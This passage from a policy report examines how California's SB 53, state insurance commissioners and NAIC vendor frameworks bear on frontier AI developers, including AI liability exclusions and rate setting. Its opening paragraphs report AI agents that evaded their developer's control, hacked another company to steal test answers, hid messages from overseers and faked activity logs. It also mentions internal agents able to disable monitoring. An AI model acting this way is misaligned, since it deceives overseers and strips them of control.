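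Their article appeared in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A late August report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception much easier to show. The report came out after Snow's statement, so the state had reached its view without the published findings. His office later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

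The agents evaded their developer's control and attacked another company without human oversight, and the law associates both kinds of conduct with catastrophe. The state can still reasonably argue that stealing test answers is far from causing mass death. But if the fourth type of incident excludes what these agents did, it will rarely apply before someone is seriously hurt. OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could disable monitoring may be a stronger candidate for this type, because those agents were not being tested for hacking.

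SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its own published framework, even when no reportable incident occurs. The framework must address internal use of models and the risk that they will circumvent oversight. In its November complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies include the published framework, the allegations closely resemble two violations of SB 53.

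Bonta nevertheless left SB 53 off the cover of the complaint, and he has not explained why. Under the older laws, he can seek an injunction and avoid arguing about whether a particular promise concerned catastrophic risk. He may also want OpenAI's records before he accuses it of breaching specific parts of its framework. He could try to amend the complaint later, so the omission does not mean he thinks OpenAI complied.

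### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed bill would have covered the attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

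That wording would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that took over only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody has been harmed. Companies would have to report more false alarms, but a short report takes little effort. The state would also not have to wait for a victim to discover the problem.

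*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law partly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. The state's decision on Hugging Face shows why both are needed, because the published details came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Those investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company responded properly to what it knew, which is one of the main things an attorney general would need to find out.

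## Insurance regulators' review of AI exclusions and liability rates

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a frontier developer to carry liability insurance. But state insurance commissioners review many of the policies that pay out when a business's use of AI hurts someone. Since 2025, insurers have been filing exclusions with the commissioners that would end much of that coverage.

Insurers mostly took on AI risk by accident. Commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for claims that a business injured someone or damaged property, traditionally did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving AI like any others. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) compares this "silent AI" to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.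 They have started the same way with AI, by writing AI exclusions, which remove AI-related losses from cover.

### The standard exclusion

Most insurers build their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published six forms that exclude generative AI (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). In its filing with the states, ISO proposed an effective date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Each form is an endorsement, an attachment that changes a policy's terms, and insurers can choose whether to use it.

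CG 40 47, the broadest version for general liability policies, removes cover for claims "arising out of" generative AI, whether they concern physical harm to people, damage to property or what insurers call "personal and advertising injury". The last category includes defamation and invasion of privacy. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

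The definition of generative AI is broad. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, reports that it covers any system that learns from data and can "create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies. A fraud detector that returns a risk score might also qualify, since a score is arguably a response, although few people would call it generative.

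The words "arising out of" extend the exclusion further because many courts read them to require only a loose causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause of the loss. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. According to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, it would not matter whether the contractor built or bought the tool.

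Some insurers have gone beyond ISO's wording. *The coverage gap* reports that W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Because the exclusion includes "alleged" use, a company could lose coverage over a plaintiff's unproven claim that it used AI.

### What a regulator can object to

State law usually lists the grounds for rejecting a form. Under Florida's insurance code, for example, the regulator must disapprove a form that contains "inconsistent, ambiguous, or misleading clauses", or exceptions that deceptively affect the risk the policy claims to cover. Other states have similar lists, which often include a ban on unfair terms.

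The easiest objection to CG 40 47 is that it is ambiguous. A regulator could ask the insurer whether the definition includes a fraud detector, a spam filter or a search engine, and require narrower wording if the insurer cannot answer. Insurers also have their own reason to be clear, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

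A regulator could also object that the remaining cover is illusory, meaning that the exclusions take away nearly everything the customer paid for. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the customer. A builder whose policy includes CG 40 47 still has cover for a collapsed scaffold, but a start-up that sells only a chatbot would have cover for little beyond accidents in its office. A regulator normally reviews a form once for all the insurer's customers, so it may approve an exclusion that is reasonable for the builder but leaves the start-up with nearly worthless cover. To avoid this, the regulator could approve the exclusion on condition that the insurer not attach it to policies for businesses whose main product is AI.

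The unfairness objection is strongest when an insurer adds the exclusion at renewal and the customer does not notice. Many states require notice when an insurer reduces coverage at renewal, and a regulator can insist that the notice be plain. The regulator could also ask why the price has not fallen. The insurer would probably answer that past claims included almost no AI losses, so excluding them saves nothing measurable. That answer is plausible. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described claims so far as "very limited".

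Insurers also have a good argument for approval. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk" (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A commissioner can reject an insurer's wording but usually cannot make the insurer sell a commercial policy. If rejecting an AI exclusion led insurers to refuse whole categories of customers, those businesses would lose their cover for fires and falls as well.

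### How states have responded

State regulators granted more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI losses from general liability policies, according to an investigation by The Information that PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* summarises. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. No state is publicly known to have refused a request, though some of the remaining requests may have been refused, and others may have been pending or withdrawn.

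The fullest count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filing systems by 31 July 2026, and 2,369 of them (58%) were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record, though the lack of one does not mean that Minnesota rejected the wording.

These numbers do not measure how many insurers use the exclusions. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states creates 40 records, and it may then attach the form to every policy or to none. In July, Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI claims would "likely increase over time" but that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to *The coverage gap*. AIG seems to have wanted the exclusions approved in advance in case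 losses rose.

State regulators have approved exclusions for a new and frightening risk before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ISO filed exclusions for terrorism, and 45 states had accepted them by early 2002. California and New York were among those that did not. Congress overrode the exclusions in November 2002 with a law that required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised federal money for the largest losses. There is no such federal backstop for AI.

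There is also no established market for replacing lost AI coverage, whereas businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber losses. Munich Re and several start-ups sell AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, but Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from an admitted insurer that would restore a contractor's lost AI coverage. Some losses may still fall under a company's other policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), written by lawyers who represent policyholders, suggests looking to cyber insurance and to technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty technology services. But PYMNTS notes that insurers are trying to cap AI losses in cyber policies too.

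### How an insurer justifies a rate

Commissioners review prices separately, under the rule that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that wants to change its rates usually compares what it collects with what it expects to pay:

Indicated change = (loss ratio + fixed expense ratio) / (1 − variable expense ratio − profit ratio) − 1

Each ratio is a share of premiums. The loss ratio covers claims. Fixed expenses, such as office costs, do not rise with the premium, while variable expenses, such as sales commissions, do. For an insurer with a loss ratio of 72%, fixed expenses of 8%, variable expenses of 25% and a target profit of 5%, the calculation is (0.72 + 0.08) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.05) − 1 = 0.80 / 0.70 − 1, or about +14%.

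A customer who paid $100 would pay about $114 under the new rate. Of that, $72 would go to claims, $8 to fixed costs, about $29 to commissions and similar costs, and about $6 to profit. The regulator can dispute any of these inputs. If it allowed a profit of only 3%, the increase would fall to about 11%.

Such disputes are common. The analytics company ZestyAI, which sells software to insurers, studied 20,183 approved rate filings and found that 44% had drawn at least one objection, which added a median of 38 days (Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026)). The sample excludes rejected filings. Review times vary widely by state. Wisconsin cleared most filings in under a day, while the median for the slowest line of insurance was 252 days in California and 220 in New York (Insurance Business' *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds*). California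 law treats a filing as approved after 60 days, but the consulting firm Milliman found that the state commonly asks insurers to waive that deadline.

The formula works well for car insurance, where an insurer has many thousands of past claims. It fails for an AI catastrophe because the loss ratio doesn't include losses from an event that has never happened. The table shows the same insurer, assuming it collects $100 million in premiums and faces the added risk of a single AI disaster that would cost it $1 billion.

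| Assumed yearly chance of the disaster | Expected yearly cost | Loss ratio | Indicated change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignored | $0 | 72% | +14% |
| 0.1% | $1 million | 73% | +16% |
| 1% | $10 million | 82% | +29% |
| 5% | $50 million | 122% | +86% |

The insurer cannot tell from its records which row is right. Even if the true chance of the disaster were 5% a year, the insurer would have a 77% chance of going five years without one. A regulator could therefore object that a 29% increase is excessive or that a 14% increase is inadequate, but would have little evidence for either objection. The disaster would also cost ten years of premiums, so the insurer would need far more capital than it could build up from the 5% profit.

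Insurers partly solve this problem for hurricanes, which are also rare and expensive, by simulating thousands of possible storms and estimating the damage to the buildings they insure. But those models draw on more than a century of weather records and well-understood physics. A comparable model for frontier AI would have to estimate how often agents escape and what they do next, even though the agents change every few months. Reliable incident data would help, which is one reason the public has an interest in the reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep confidential.

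Under the ban on unfair discrimination, an insurer may charge one customer more than another if the difference reflects expected costs. An insurer could sensibly charge less to a hospital that checks its AI's recommendations than to one that does not, but it may have no claims data to show how much less.

### Policies that states do not review

All of this applies mainly to ordinary policies from admitted insurers. The table compares them with the kinds of cover a frontier developer is more likely to use.

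| Type of cover | Does the state review wording and price? | What regulators do check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy from an admitted insurer | Usually | Compliance with state law and the insurer's solvency |
| Large commercial policy from an admitted insurer | Often not | Mainly the insurer's solvency and conduct |
| Surplus lines policy | Mostly not | The insurer's eligibility, the broker's licence and taxes |
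| Captive insurer | Generally not | The captive's capital and business plan |
| Self-insurance | No policy exists | Nothing under insurance law |

The exemption for large businesses is based on the assumption that they have lawyers and brokers to negotiate for them. New York, for example, lets specially licensed insurers in its "Free Trade Zone" cover large or unusual risks without filing their forms and rates. This is reasonable for disputes between two rich companies, but it doesn't account for the people a policyholder might injure, who had no part in the negotiations but may depend on the policy for compensation.

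Under a 2010 federal law, only the policyholder's home state can regulate the sale of a surplus lines policy. For OpenAI and Anthropic that state is California, which would supervise the broker and collect the tax but would not normally approve the policy's wording. Some surplus lines insurers were already excluding AI before the ISO forms took effect, according to Big I. Because the Trades Coverage count includes only admitted insurers, the true number of exclusions is probably higher.

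A captive is an insurance company that belongs to the business it insures. Its regulator, often in Vermont, Delaware or Bermuda, makes sure it can pay claims, but has little reason to protect the customer from the insurer when they are the same business. Self-insurance is simpler, because the company sets money aside for claims or pays them as they arise.

### What frontier developers carry

Trout lists technology errors and omissions, general liability and cyber as the policies most relevant to a developer. When he wrote in 2025, brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, such as harm from hallucinations. But existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which could leave many of the disasters that the frontier AI laws address uncovered.

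Little is public about how much insurance AI developers hold. OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Insurance Journal (2025), although another source put the figure significantly lower. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* that the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. OpenAI had discussed creating a captive insurer and setting aside investors' money to insure itself.

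Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). In the same filing, it disclosed uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses and rising costs for insuring its directors and officers (Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company was reportedly using some of its own funds, according to EconoFact. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance coverage would have paid for a fifth of a settlement that size.

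It is not publicly known which insurers wrote OpenAI's coverage or whether any state reviewed the policy wording. Quite possibly none did, given the exemptions for large and unusual risks. Federal securities regulators may now know more about Anthropic's insurance than any insurance commissioner does, because the company had to describe the risk to investors.

Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution in Unfair Competition Law cases that the attorney general brings. OpenAI itself would therefore have to pay any penalty under that law in Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit. This preserves the penalty's deterrent effect but leaves insurers with no financial reason to help prevent the violation.

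### Could insurers regulate safety themselves?

Some scholars hope insurers could make developers safer, which commissioners cannot do. An insurer that must pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the customer, demand precautions and charge more for carelessness. It can also adjust its demands much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, points to car insurance. Insurers have supported safety training and devices that track how people drive, and deaths per mile fell greatly over the twentieth century. But roads, seat belts, emergency medicine and many other things also improved, so it is hard to tell from the overall decline how much insurers contributed.

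Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the threats change quickly and one flaw can affect thousands of customers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, presents it as a success. Applicants must answer long questionnaires about their security, and those with good safeguards pay less. A less favorable report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, found that insurers have leverage over executives, but that most damage from malicious hackers remains uninsured and methods of pricing it are still immature (FDD 2025). Questionnaires may also reward superficial compliance, a criticism of insurers that Trout records.

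Trout offers a way to think about these mixed results. Insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful because someone else will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He expects little benefit for everyday product failures, where careless companies already lose customers and face lawsuits. The benefit could be larger for rare catastrophes that injure outsiders, since developers racing for market share may neglect these risks and overconfident founders may underestimate them.

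Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, which did not fund the research. He acknowledges that the present market is unlikely to produce this benefit without government intervention.

Price alone would probably not be enough. If a developer had $1 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% chance each year, the insurer's expected cost would be $10 million a year. Safety work that halved the risk might save the developer $5 million a year in premiums. OpenAI earns that in less than an hour, so the saving would hardly justify delaying a model. The power to refuse cover would give an insurer much more influence, but only if the developer needed the policy to operate.

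Correlated losses are another difficulty. An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times, but a defect in one model could affect many customers at once, and the same insurer might also cover the developer. An insurer also cannot spread the risk across many frontier developers, because there are only a handful.

The largest possible damages exceed any private policy. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of property and casualty cover, and that about $1.1 trillion of spare capital backs all such insurance in the United States, including homes and cars. A $100 billion AI disaster would use up about 9% of that capital. Human extinction cannot be insured against, although precautions against smaller disasters might make it less likely.

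Developers may be able to pay victims more than their insurers could. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. That is more than six times Trout's upper limit for a company's insurance. However, Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so much of that money may be gone when a victim needs it. For developers this rich, the best argument for insurance is that it would give an outsider a financial reason to inspect them, and compensating victims is a secondary benefit.

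### Proposals for compulsory cover

If developers will not buy enough insurance voluntarily, a legislature could require it, as nearly every state does for drivers. Whether this improved safety would depend on what the mandate covered and who provided the insurance. Trout warns against a broad mandate for ordinary risks, which developers could satisfy with routine policies from insurers that know little about AI. He prefers a narrow mandate for catastrophes that injure third parties, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. Each developer would then lose money if another's recklessness led to a claim, so each would want the insurer to inspect everyone thoroughly.

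Trout would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. Such a captive could hold money for victims, but no outsider would check the developer's safety work. OpenAI's interest in a captive is therefore only partly reassuring.

Nuclear power is the main model for a backstop. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor must carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law then caps the industry's liability, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a similar backstop for AI, along with a shared database of incidents, licensed verifiers to assess safety, and an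 NAIC working group on exclusions. Allen mainly worries that businesses will be slow to adopt AI they cannot insure, but the database and verifiers would also help insurers that want to base premiums on safety.

Reactor operators need a federal licence and the government inspects them, so nuclear insurers add to an existing safety system. AI insurers would have to supply much of that system themselves, which weakens the comparison. An insurance mandate could also act as a ban if no insurer would sell the required amount of coverage. Insurers would then decide who may build frontier models, a power no legislature has given to its own officials. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring only as much coverage as the market can supply, or by adding a government backstop for any required coverage beyond that.

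A commissioner almost certainly could not require AI developers to carry insurance without new legislation. Commissioners have only the powers that statutes give them, and their general powers apply to insurers and the people who sell insurance, not to businesses that might need it. Compulsory car insurance and workers' compensation both come from statutes that require drivers and employers to have coverage. An attorney general could try to get a developer to agree to carry insurance as part of a settlement, but the agreement would bind only that developer.

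Under existing law, commissioners could still refuse an unclear exclusion, require insurers to report how often they attach one, and license a mutual insurer if developers chose to form one. New York's superintendent of financial services may have another option from January, because the RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements for large developers. The office could perhaps ask each developer how much coverage it has, who provides it, and what the policy excludes.

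## Insurance regulators' oversight of AI models that insurers buy

Insurance commissioners can also reach a frontier developer through the insurers that use its models. Insurers use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover (underwriting) and handle claims. They often buy it from other companies, and may need those companies' help when regulators ask about a decision.

### The 2023 model bulletin

The NAIC explained what regulators expect in its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, which it adopted in December 2023. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it too, according to Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*. Under the bulletin, an insurer should:

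- keep a written programme for its use of AI, with senior managers accountable for it;
- test its AI systems for errors and unfair discrimination, and check whether their performance changes over time;
- investigate vendors before buying from them, and seek contracts that provide audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators;
- keep records of all this for examiners.

The bulletin calls for those contract terms only "where appropriate and available". If a developer offers every customer the same terms, without audit rights, the insurer can say the rights were unavailable and still buy the model. The bulletin also creates no new offences, so a regulator who finds a poor AI programme still has to show that the insurer broke an existing law, such as the ban on unfair claims practices.

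### Discrimination rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado has binding rules. A 2021 statute, SB 21-169, bans insurers from using outside consumer data (such as credit scores and shopping habits), or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. An insurer can break the law without intending to discriminate if its model produces disproportionately bad outcomes for a protected group and the insurer's expected costs do not reasonably explain the difference.

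Colorado's insurance division is applying the statute to one type of insurance at a time. Its governance regulation has covered life insurers since November 2023, and private car and health insurers since October 2025. Covered insurers must keep an inventory of their data and models, document their testing, have a process for choosing vendors, and report to the division. It is less clear how the statute applies to a general-purpose model that reads only the customer's own file. The insurer could argue that it uses no outside consumer data, even though the developer trained the model on a vast amount of text about people.

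New York's Department of Financial Services explained how it applies the state's existing bans on discrimination to insurers' AI models in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. The bans, rather than the letter, bind insurers. Under the letter, an insurer should check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, whether the effect has a legitimate reason, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The insurer may not simply accept a vendor's assurance that the model is fair. The letter covers underwriting and pricing but does not directly address claims.

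An insurer can do much of this testing without the developer's help by comparing the model's results for different groups. The rules can therefore work for a general-purpose model whose inner workings are secret, but they also put little pressure on the developer to disclose anything.

### What examiners ask

Since March 2026, 12 states have been testing a common set of questions about insurers' AI. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states added the questions to examinations already planned, while others sent them separately. Hilton reports in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part.

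PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) notes that the questionnaire is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, as the association now calls it, has four parts. Examiners can ask an insurer:

- how many AI systems it uses, and for what;
- how it governs and tests them;
- for details of each high-risk model, including the version, the vendor's name, its known limitations and whether the insurer can modify it;
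- what data the models use and where it came from.

In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening its pilot. The revised questionnaire has new guidance on machine learning, which includes the statistical models insurers have long used to set prices. Other changes matter more to frontier developers. Insurers must now count generative and agentic models separately. According to a staff summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, regulators also added a question about how insurers oversee third-party models and an explicit request for an inventory of models.

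The public results of the pilot so far are mostly changes to the questions. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, gave the working group some evidence about insurers' practices in August. He said that when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was "in the loop". He heard most of this in conversation and had not seen much documentation. AM Best does not collect this information systematically, but his account suggests that asking for documents is worthwhile.

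Imsirovic also pointed out that asking for a model's name and version can miss changes in what it is able to do. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they had ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. An insurer could keep the same model but give it more time, better tools or permission to make payments. Examiners therefore need to know what the insurer lets the model do, as well as which model it is.

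### Example: a claims system built on a frontier model

Suppose a car insurer buys access to a general-purpose model directly from a frontier developer. The model reads each of the insurer's 100,000 claims a year and recommends whether to pay, and an employee approves the recommendation. The developer then updates the model, and wrongful denials rise from 1% of claims to 3%. If nobody notices for three months, the insurer will wrongly deny about 500 more claims than it would have with the old version.

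State laws on claims handling generally require insurers to conduct a reasonable investigation and explain denials accurately. The examiner can demand the claim files, the model's recommendations and any tests the insurer ran before and after the update. Records of how long employees spent on each claim would be especially useful. If employees approved nearly every denial within seconds, their review did little to check the model's recommendations.

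| What the examiner wants | What the insurer must provide | What a contract could secure | What the developer may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and final decisions | Its records | Logs that last until the next examination | Little, if the insurer has copies |
| Tests of the June update | Its own results | Advance notice and temporary access to the old version | To keep the old version available forever |
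| The developer's safety tests | Any results it has received | Summaries or outside audit reports | Full results, especially for unreleased models |
| Training data and model weights | Usually nothing, because it has neither | Probably nothing | Both, as trade secrets |
| Escapes by the developer's agents | What it knows | Notice of incidents that affect its data | Details of incidents that did not affect the insurer |

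Notice of the update would have been the most valuable contract term here, because the insurer could have tested the new version before using it. But Imsirovic said testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls an insurer runs itself. A large insurer has a better chance of negotiating these terms than a small one.

The insurer could also ask the developer to reimburse it for mistakes, though software suppliers usually cap the amount. No contract can transfer the insurer's legal responsibility to the developer. Some terms also restrict the insurer. For instance, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. OpenAI could cite that rule if the insurer's employees had approved denials without reading them.

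The developer may have to provide some information. Many states' examination laws follow an NAIC model law that lets a commissioner subpoena any person for information relevant to an insurer's examination. That power would easily cover a narrow request about the June update, but not a request for every safety test the developer has ever run. A developer in another state could also make the commissioner go to court to enforce the subpoena.

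A subpoena also does not let a commissioner set standards for the developer. The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that Rhode Island's Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer asked how regulators could impose direct requirements on outside service providers over which they lacked authority. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, replied that legislatures could give attorneys general or insurance departments that authority.

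For now, the commissioner's main sanctions apply to the insurer, which may have to reopen the denied claims, pay a fine or stop using the model.

### The proposed registry of vendors

Regulators have been drafting a framework that would let them deal with vendors directly. The table compares the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) with its narrower successor, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026).

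| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before insurers may use a vendor's models or data | Voluntary |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and reviews of medical care | Pricing and underwriting of property and casualty insurance |
| Regulators' review | Approval of the vendor's governance before full registration | Shared registry with no set approval step |
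| Information on request | Documentation, test results, change logs and audit trails | Much the same |
| If the vendor refuses | State may bar insurers from using the model | Same |

Under the July draft, a senior leader at each registered vendor would certify every year that its governance works and that its models and data comply with insurance law wherever insurers use them. Vendors would also report major changes to a model. These reports would have helped in the claims example, but the draft doesn't cover claims.

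Registration would be voluntary, but a state could still ban insurers from using an unregistered vendor's model for pricing or underwriting if the vendor did not give a regulator the information requested about it.

The July draft was still under revision at the NAIC's summer meeting in August. Regulators hoped to have both the framework and the examination questions ready to adopt at the fall meeting, but it is unclear whether they adopted either.

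### Would the framework cover a general-purpose model?

In the claims example, the July draft would not apply. Whether it would apply is less clear if the same insurer uses the model for underwriting.

The draft defines a pricing model as one "constructed for the purposes of" developing rates or premiums, and an underwriting model as one "designed to" inform or automate an insurer's decisions. A general-purpose model fits neither definition. If a software company built an underwriting tool on such a model, the tool would count as an underwriting model and the software company would be the vendor. The frontier developer would be the vendor's supplier, and so one step further from the regulator.

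The draft could still cover the developer through its definition of data. Underwriting data covers information from outside the insurer that feeds an underwriting model, including "output from other models supplied by third-parties". For example, an insurer might use a frontier model to turn a building inspector's report into a list of hazards, which a second model uses to decide whether to insure the building. The list could count as underwriting data and make the developer a data vendor. The developer would reply that the insurer produced the list itself from its own documents, using a general tool.

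The December draft would have covered the developer more easily, because it applied to any organisation that "engages with an insurer" to provide models or their outputs for listed uses, including claims. A developer that sold directly to an insurer for claims work would probably have qualified, but one that sold through a software company might not have, because it had no dealings with the insurer.

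Regulators could settle the question by covering any company that knowingly supplies a model for a regulated insurance decision, whether directly or through another vendor. They would also have to limit what the company must disclose. A developer can reasonably explain how its model performs on insurance documents, but an insurance department has little use for information about the developer's work related to biological weapons.

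### The industry's objections

Insurers' trade groups have criticised both projects. ACLI, which represents life insurers, wanted vendor registration to be voluntary and limited to AI models. The July draft made registration voluntary but still included data vendors.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association doubted that the registry would be voluntary in practice, and argued that insurers should not lose useful tools because a vendor withholds proprietary information. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, expected insurers to encourage their vendors to register. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania said that alternatives would seem to require legislation, which might differ between states. A voluntary registry is therefore quicker to set up, but it depends on insurers persuading their vendors to register, and they may have little influence over a frontier developer.

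The most convincing objection was to the annual certification. Bryan Rehor of the analytics company ZestyAI said that a vendor could not certify compliance in every state because it does not control how an insurer uses its product. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that vendors have many staff that regulators lack and so should take responsibility for what they build, though he accepted that insurers have responsibilities too. Rehor's objection is even stronger for a general-purpose model, which customers can use in ways that the developer never sees. It would make more sense for the developer to certify that its documentation and test results are accurate.

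The American InsurTech Council, a technology trade group, objected that a public registry would reveal which vendors insurers use. McKenney and Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada answered that this information is already public for pricing and underwriting models. It may not be public for claims models, so the objection could matter more if regulators extend the framework to them.

Vendors also worry about confidentiality. The NAIC is not subject to open records laws, and under the July draft it would share confidential submissions only with states that can protect them. But the submissions could also be stolen. According to the August NAIC minutes, the association had suffered a cybersecurity event several weeks earlier, which led it to plan a security review of a separate portal for reporting cyber incidents. A registry holding frontier developers' technical documents would need at least as much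 scrutiny.

Mutual insurers complained that the project duplicated existing rules. Mary Block of Vermont replied that it began because insurers and vendors had themselves complained that the states had no uniform framework.

### How much leverage this gives over frontier safety

Commissioners can strongly influence how insurers use a frontier model, but they have little influence over how the developer trains or tests it, partly because a state ban would barely reduce a large developer's revenue. Suppose insurers provide 2% of OpenAI's $50 billion in annualized revenue, or $1 billion, and a state with 3% of that business bans insurers from using its models. OpenAI would lose $30 million a year, or about five hours of revenue. A company that sells only to insurers would lose a much larger share of its revenue.

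A ban by many states would be more serious, and the pilot could make one easier to coordinate. If examiners in 12 states record which vendors insurers use, they may find that much of the industry depends on the same few models. Imsirovic warned that a single weakness at a shared provider could affect many insurers at once. That would be a solvency problem as well as a consumer one, so commissioners would have good reason to question the developer jointly.

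Regulators would still ask mostly about insurance. An examiner can ask whether a model treats customers fairly, but has no obvious reason to ask whether it could help someone build a weapon. Insurance oversight and AI safety overlap most for AI agents. Stolyarov gave the example of an agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage space. To prevent that, a commissioner could press the insurer to limit the agent's permissions, log its actions and have a reliable way to stop it. If enough insurers asked developers for those features, the developers' other customers would benefit too. This oversight would not make a developer's internal tests more secure.

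California's insurance department is surveying insurers about their AI and the role of outside vendors to help decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The survey began in November, and answers are due on 30 December. The department has also invited technology developers to a public workshop on 15 December.

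## Court challenges to state AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota

Federal courts can also limit state power over AI developers. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the attorneys general of Colorado and Minnesota to stop them from enforcing new AI laws. The US Justice Department supported xAI in both cases. Colorado repealed its law before a judge ruled on it. The judge in Minnesota refused to block that state's law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. OpenAI can raise many of the same arguments against the states suing it.

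### Colorado's AI Act

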